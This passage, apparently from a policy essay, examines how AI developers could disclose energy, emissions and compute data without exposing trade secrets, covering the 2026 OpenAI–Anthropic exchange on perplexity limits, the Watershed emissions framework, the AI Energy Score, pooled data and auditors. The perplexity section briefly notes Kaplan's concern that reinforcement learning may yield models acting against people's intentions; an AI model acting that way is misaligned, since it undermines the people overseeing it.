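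Linking environmental reporting to compute transparency would have some advantages. Safety regulators generally get larger budgets and more political attention than the bodies that review data centres' water reports, and inspections for one purpose could catch false figures given for the other. An organised request is sometimes enough to get companies to disclose data. In 2024, when the Foundation Model Transparency Index began asking companies to submit reports, several disclosed their training compute and hardware for the first time, according to Wan and colleagues.

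Residents need public yearly totals, while safety officials need prompt, detailed reports that they can keep confidential. If one law covered both, the confidentiality rules for the safety reports would probably apply to the yearly totals too. Under separate laws, a safety regulator could still consult whatever the environmental agency had published.

### The perplexity exchange

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published figures that would interest rivals much more than an electricity bill would. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November, reports OpenAI's measurements of how well its models predict text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed the measure as a basis for shared safety standards. Developers could adopt common limits and not pass each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

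A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next. Pretraining loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, measured on text it hasn't seen. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of that loss, and lower is better for both. A model with a loss of 2 has a perplexity of about 7.4, so its predictions are as uncertain, on average, as a choice among 7.4 equally likely tokens.

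Perplexity has an advantage over compute because it measures a result. A developer that finds a more efficient training method gets a lower perplexity from the same FLOP, so a limit on perplexity would catch progress that a compute threshold misses. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a member of the evaluation group METR who considers perplexity "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason.

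Companies can't easily compare their models' per-token loss or perplexity, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 500, but one divides it into 250 tokens and the other into 200. The first has a loss of 2 per token and a perplexity of 7.4, and the second has a loss of 2.5 per token and a perplexity of 12.2. Regulators could fix this by measuring loss per character, but developers also train on different data, which is harder to correct for.

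On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't propose a first limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty for breaking the rules.

Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, acknowledged that developers rarely share this kind of data and published Anthropic's own loss curve. The curve goes back to the first Claude model of 2023 and includes three models that Anthropic hadn't released. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) summarises the three reasons Kaplan gave for not relying on loss alone.

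Loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also thinks developers could easily cheat by training a model in a way that worsened its loss without making it less capable. A limit would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds, citing Anthropic's post, that developers could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

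Other evidence partly supports the first objection. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open reasoning models whose base models had equal perplexity. Their capability still rose about half as fast as that of the best open models overall (95% range: 35% to 75%). If closed models behave the same way, which he calls far from certain, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the pace of progress. OpenAI's curve barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, then began to fall steeply with GPT-5.3. Caputo was therefore right about where progress was coming from in early 2025, but pretraining has since become important again.

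The most interesting fact for the secrecy argument is that either company published at all. 机器之心 describes loss curves as among the most closely guarded secrets of the leading developers, because they reflect the combined quality of a company's data, design and methods. Pachocki admitted that publishing would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but judged the need for shared safety measures more important. His reason may well be sincere, but the figures also showed rapid improvement at a company preparing to sell shares, and drew public thanks from people who often criticise it.

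The exchange also followed the pattern Grossman and Milgrom predicted. Once OpenAI had published, Anthropic's silence became conspicuous. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thanked OpenAI for sharing "more than Anthropic did", Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to follow, and Anthropic did so within twelve days. Google had hoped other developers would follow when it published its energy per prompt in August 2025, but a year later neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had disclosed its emissions. The loss curves had a small, expert audience that was ready to think less of a company for withholding them, while energy figures have had no such audience among the people whose opinions developers value most.

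A developer could reasonably reply that publishing the loss makes its energy figures more sensitive. Loss measures how well a model predicts, but not the resources used to train it. A rival that also knew the training energy could estimate the compute and compare the developer's methods with its own. Anthropic has already made a rough version of that comparison possible, because McCandlish announced his ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP at almost the same time as Kaplan published the curve. Assuming H100s at 40% utilisation, that ceiling also implies that most of the year's Claude models each took less than about 59,000 megawatt-hours to train, an energy limit that Anthropic has never stated directly.

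## Can figures be published without exposing trade secrets?

By announcing a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP, McCandlish told outsiders roughly how large Anthropic's training runs had been without giving a figure for any one model. Developers could blur their energy and emissions figures in similar ways, or show the exact figures only to people who promise to keep them secret. These options differ in how much they hide from the public and from rivals:

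| Way of reporting | What the public learns | What a rival learns |
|---|---|---|
| Company total with a separate line for AI | How fast AI's footprint is growing | The rough size of the AI hardware fleet |
| Figures published a year or more late | The trend, but too late to influence a new project | Little about current capacity or efficiency |
| Ranges | The scale of a training run or site | Little more than it could already estimate, if the range is wide |
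| Energy per token for a class of models | How much energy a smaller model would save | The average cost of serving the class |
| Standard test scores | How models compare under the same conditions | A model's approximate size, but little about how efficiently the developer runs it |
| Pooled anonymous data | Better national forecasts, but nothing about any one company | An industry average to compare itself with |
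| Reports to a regulator only | Nothing directly | Nothing, unless the reports leak |
| Figures checked by an outside auditor | The same figures, with more reason to trust them | Only what the company publishes |

### Blurring a published figure

Google has already combined the first three methods. In 2022, its researchers wrote that AI had used 10–15% of the company's electricity in 2019, 2020 and 2021. They reported AI's share separately, gave it as a range, and published it after a delay of at least several months. Rivals could not have used it to work out the compute of a particular model.

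A similar figure would reveal more today, because AI fleets are much larger and rivals care more about their size. If a company used 40 terawatt-hours in a year and reported that AI accounted for 30–40% of it, outsiders could calculate that its AI computers and their cooling drew 1.4 to 1.8 gigawatts on average. They still wouldn't know how that power was split between the company's own models and its cloud customers' models.

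Most companies haven't even taken the less revealing step of reporting their data centres separately from the rest of the business. *Information Is Power* (Maksimov, 2026) cites a 2024 study of thirteen major data centre operators. The study found that only Meta and Apple regularly reported their data centres' electricity use separately, and only Google had revealed how much its AI hardware used.

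Publishing figures after a delay protects a fast-growing company well. OpenAI's capacity has roughly tripled each year, so a year-old total would reflect about a third of its current capacity. The delay would matter little to corporate customers because they usually calculate their emissions for the previous year. It would hurt residents more than customers if a project went ahead before the figures for a similar site came out.

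Ranges work better for reporting a training run's emissions than a company's yearly total. If Meta had reported the emissions from Llama 3.1 405B as 5,000 to 15,000 tonnes, the guesses that gave a 2.5-fold range for its compute would have given a 7.5-fold range. The public would still have known that the run emitted thousands of tonnes. But in yearly totals, a range that wide would hide gradual improvement. Emissions fell by about 8% after the British and American reporting rules, and a cut of that size would rarely move a company into a lower band.

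*Texas makes it harder to track where new data centers are being built* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the state's grid operator, ERCOT, decided on 3 December to publish only the county of each proposed data centre, and only with the developer's permission, after developers raised security concerns about exact coordinates. It is too early to tell whether the change will persuade more developers to agree to publication. The state's Public Utility Commission considers even the county too sensitive.

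Publishing the average energy use of a class of models would hide each model's size while giving customers much of what they need. Reasoning models can use about 30 times as much energy as smaller models, so a customer choosing between the two classes wouldn't need an exact figure for either. Each class would have to include several models, though, or the average would be one model's figure.

Averages can also make a company look better than it is, as Google's median for Gemini does by leaving out the heaviest prompts. If a developer halved its energy per token but served three times as many tokens, it would use 50% more electricity. A per-token figure is therefore a poor substitute for a company total, though it is much more useful to a customer than the total.

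### The August 2026 framework

*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, the accounting framework for companies that buy AI services, lists in detail what developers should disclose. John Bistline of Watershed, the carbon accounting firm working with Anthropic, led the project, with contributors from Watershed, Stanford University and Tsinghua University. Watershed has a business interest in getting more data from developers, and its work for Anthropic may have encouraged it to keep the requests realistic.

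The framework has three tiers, and a customer uses the most precise one it has data for. In the Spend Tier, the customer multiplies its spending on AI by 0.134 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent per dollar, an average for data processing and hosting. In the Activity Tier, it multiplies the number of tokens by an estimate of the energy used per token. In the Provider Tier, it uses the developer's published figure for emissions per million tokens.

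In the paper's worked example of the Activity Tier, a company spends $100,000 a year to send 13.2 billion input tokens and receive 4.4 billion output tokens. At 0.32 watt-hours per thousand input tokens and 0.96 per thousand output tokens, the computers use about 8,400 kilowatt-hours. With a PUE of 1.45 and a grid that emits 0.282 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, that produces about 3.5 tonnes of emissions. Making the hardware adds 0.3 tonnes and training adds 1.8, for a total of about 5.5, close to the paper's 5.4.

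No customer can properly use the Provider Tier yet, because Google is the only leading developer to publish per-prompt figures of this kind, and customers can't link those figures to the model or region they use. Many customers can't use the Activity Tier either, because companies that run chat assistants often don't tell customers how many tokens they have used.

Bistline's team lists fifteen fields for developers to fill in, in order of priority:

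| Priority | Fields |
|---|---|
| Essential | Model family; energy per 1,000 tokens; market-based and location-based emissions per million tokens; region where the model runs |
| Important | Separate energy figures for input and output tokens; training emissions per million tokens; share of power generated on site; PUE; period the data cover; date the data expire |
| Optional | Emissions from making the hardware; method used; outside assurance; water use per kilowatt-hour |

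The team accepts that developers have legitimate reasons to withhold details of the energy used in training, the length of a training run, the number of tokens a model will serve, the schedule for replacing hardware, batch sizes, utilisation and the energy use of particular models. Withholding the last of these conflicts with the second essential field, which requires that figure for each model family. The compromise is to let a developer give one blended number for input and output tokens.

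Blending input and output tokens into one figure hides a little from rivals. The paper's made-up example has a PUE of 1.10 and uses 1.20 watt-hours per thousand output tokens. A rival that assumed H100s draw 1 kilowatt and cost $2 an hour each would estimate that a million output tokens cost about $2.60. The blended figure is 0.48 watt-hours per thousand tokens. If an output token takes three times as much energy as an input token, the output figure could be anywhere from 0.72, if half the tokens were output, to 1.20, if a tenth were. The rival's estimate would then range from about $1.60 to $2.60.

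The list protects model size better because it leaves out the chip type and batch size. But the framework calls for developers to update the data within two quarters, so they couldn't protect themselves by delaying publication for long.

The default values give some developers a reason to withhold their figures. The default energy per token for large cloud companies comes from Google's median prompt, assumed to be 500 tokens long. A less efficient developer on a large cloud would therefore look as efficient as Google until it published its own figure. The default for unknown providers is more than twice as high, so those providers have more reason to publish. If the framework used a pessimistic default for everyone, withholding figures would hurt developers more, as in the Grossman and Milgrom argument.

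Developers can also make a product look cleaner by choosing how to allocate clean power. Suppose a company uses 10 terawatt-hours of electricity, half of it for AI, and has contracts for 5 terawatt-hours of wind power. If it assigned all the wind power to AI, it could report zero market-based emissions for its models without buying any more clean power. Location-based figures avoid this problem because they exclude such contracts. Bistline's team wants companies to divide contracted clean power among their products in proportion to each product's electricity use, and to disclose how they did it.

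### Training emissions per token

To make training emissions less revealing, the framework has developers divide them by the number of tokens the model will serve over its life. If training emitted 10,000 tonnes and the model served 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) tokens, the calculation is:

10,000 tonnes ÷ 10¹⁴ tokens = 10,000,000 kg ÷ 100,000,000 million tokens = 0.1 kg per million tokens

At 0.1 kilograms per million tokens, a customer that used 17,600 million tokens would add 1,760 kilograms to its footprint, without needing to know the training run's total emissions or how many tokens the model serves. A rival couldn't recover those two numbers from the ratio alone, because a 1,000-tonne run for a model serving 10¹³ tokens and a 100,000-tonne run for one serving 10¹⁵ both give the same ratio.

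A rival can learn more from the ratio if it can estimate one of the two numbers. ChatGPT handled about 2.5 billion queries a day in mid-2025. At 500 tokens each, that comes to 10¹⁴ tokens in 80 days, though OpenAI divides the traffic among several models. If a rival could narrow a model's lifetime tokens to a threefold range, it could use the ratio to narrow the training emissions to a threefold range too. Its compute estimate would then have about the same 7.5-fold range as if the developer had published a threefold range of emissions.

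A developer could also reveal the secret by updating the ratio. Suppose it divides training emissions by the tokens served so far, and the figure falls from 0.10 to 0.08 kilograms per million tokens. The number of tokens must have grown by a quarter. If the company had announced that it served 25 trillion tokens in the meantime, anyone could work out that the earlier total was 100 trillion and that training emitted 10,000 tonnes. Dividing by a fixed forecast of lifetime tokens would prevent this.

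However, a forecast is easy to manipulate. A developer that expected 10¹⁵ tokens instead of 10¹⁴ could report a tenth of the training emissions per token, and outsiders couldn't check the forecast. In the paper's example, training makes up 5% of the customer's footprint if the model serves 10¹⁵ tokens and 83% if it serves 10¹³.

The developer also has to decide what counts as training, and leaving out experiments and failed runs could reduce the ratio substantially.

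This method works well for customers, who need only their share of the emissions. It is much less useful to policymakers and researchers, because it hides the size of the training run from them as well as from rivals.

### The AI Energy Score's offer

Developers of closed models have had a chance to publish test results without revealing how they run their models. According to ESG News' *Salesforce, Partners Unveil AI Energy Score to Benchmark Energy Efficiency*, Salesforce, the AI companies Hugging Face and Cohere, and Carnegie Mellon University launched the AI Energy Score in 2025. It rated 166 models on ten tasks, such as generating and summarising text, and gave them one to five stars.

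A developer of a closed model can run the AI Energy Score test on its own computers and upload the logs. Under the terms on the *Submission Portal*, the organisers may publish the energy results but not the developer's proprietary settings. The developer must declare that the logs are accurate and unaltered.

Salesforce, which helped create the scheme, was the first developer to disclose results under it. In 2025 Hugging Face's *AI Models Hiding Their Energy Footprint?* reported that providers of closed models had not submitted their production models or shared the data in any other way. Their absence suggests that the secrecy of their settings wasn't the only obstacle, but they had other reasons to doubt the test.

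The AI Energy Score test doesn't batch requests, so it can greatly overstate a commercial service's energy use. A closed developer might reasonably not want to publish that figure. Its software for closed models is also built for NVIDIA's H100, so Google couldn't use it unchanged to test Gemini on Google's own chips.

The same conditions that make the test fair could also reveal a model's size. Every model runs the same tasks on the same chip, and the leaderboard includes open models of known size, so a rival could estimate a closed model's size from open models with similar scores. Mixture-of-experts designs would make the estimate less reliable, and publishing only the star ratings would hide most of this information. A developer that cared more about hiding its serving methods than its model's size might still prefer the test to publishing a figure from its real service.

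Developers can make the measurements without a public scheme. The University of Michigan's *AI energy use* (2026) describes free software that companies can run on private models and hardware.

### Pooling the data

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, who estimate data centre electricity use for the American government, have proposed a repository that would publish companies' energy data without identifying the companies (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024, *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*). Companies would submit their data to the repository's operator, which would anonymise and combine them before publication, with help from organisations that already do this for other industries. The researchers also wanted the repository to cover computing capacity, typical equipment and types of work, which companies often consider proprietary.

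The laboratory's next report, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), lacked data that such a pool could supply. The team had to guess how busy AI servers are when they answer requests. The previous report had assumed 40% of full capacity. After talking to industry experts, the team lowered this to a level that reaches only 20% by 2030, but it still had no verifiable data. Its sources also disagreed about how much power idle servers draw. Some thought it might be 50% of rated power, while a hardware architect supported the team's figure of 20%.

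Raising both of these numbers from 20% to 30% increased the forecast electricity use of American data centres in 2030 from 649 to 782 terawatt-hours. The increase of 133 terawatt-hours is more than two thirds of what those data centres used in 2024. A handful of companies could remove most of this uncertainty by contributing their figures to two industry averages, which would not reveal any one company's figure.

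A pooled total can still reveal roughly how much the largest developer used if the pool is small. Suppose several developers report using a combined 10 terawatt-hours of electricity, of which the largest used 6 and the second largest used 3. The second can subtract its own use and learn that the largest used at most 7. AI computing is concentrated enough for this to be a problem, so the pool's operator would sometimes have to publish ranges or withhold a total.

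Newer methods may allow companies to share data without handing it all to one operator. Boston University's *Privacy Meets AI* (2025) describes a project in which data centres would coordinate their power use with the grid while sharing only limited information with one another. The project is meant to keep the grid stable, not to inform the public about emissions.

### Reports that only officials see

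Some of the most useful data would mean little to the general public. Maksimov describes an incident in Virginia in which voltage fluctuations caused 60 data centres to switch to their own generators at once. Grid operators then had too much electricity and had to cut output from power stations. To prepare for such events, operators need each site's protection settings and detailed readings of its power use. Developers can supply this data in confidence.

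Regulators are starting to collect more of this kind of information. 商傳媒 reports that FERC has approved a proposal for utilities to list customers that use 50 megawatts or more in a register of large loads. Maksimov wants Congress to require data centres to tell the EIA how much electricity they use for training and for inference. The agency would publish only anonymous totals. The topics the EIA listed for its pilot surveys in April didn't include that split between training and inference.

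Confidential reports don't help residents, customers or investors, who can't see them. They may not reduce emissions either, since the facilities in Tomar's study cut theirs significantly only after their figures became public. Secrecy also doesn't guarantee cooperation, as the EU found with its data-centre database.

A regulator could let selected researchers study the confidential data and publish their findings. The EIA is preparing security agreements to give researchers this kind of access to individual survey responses. They could then study questions about the industry that can't be settled from totals, such as whether newer AI sites are more efficient than older ones. They still couldn't tell a town how much electricity its local data centre used.

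### Outside auditors

An auditor can check a published figure without revealing the numbers behind it. For training emissions per token, the auditor could inspect the electricity bills, computing-time records and token forecast, then confirm only the ratio. This would remove the metric's main weakness, but Bistline's team makes outside assurance optional.

Amazon already uses an auditor, Apex, to verify its cloud emissions data. In April 2026, AWS launched a console that shows customers their emissions by service and region. But the console gives no figure per token, and its published method doesn't separately list the service through which AWS sells AI models.

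AI developers have recently given outsiders much deeper access for safety work. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators, including METR, let them publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

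Copying this for energy data would be easier in one respect, because an energy auditor could do most of the work in a short visit each year without studying unreleased models. Renting computing capacity makes it harder, because the electricity meters belong to companies such as Amazon and SpaceX. Anthropic could show the auditor its records of chip use, but the auditor would need those companies' cooperation to match the records to actual electricity consumption.

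A safety evaluator can redact a sensitive detail and still publish its conclusion, but in an energy report the sensitive detail may be the only number that matters. The developer and auditor would therefore have to agree in advance what to publish, such as a ratio, a range or a year-old total. Otherwise the developer could let the auditor see everything and then redact the result.

An auditor hired to check one figure can't make the company publish a more informative one, even with full access. The auditor could truthfully certify a flattering median. To prevent this, the rules would have to specify which figures companies report, as financial reporting rules do.
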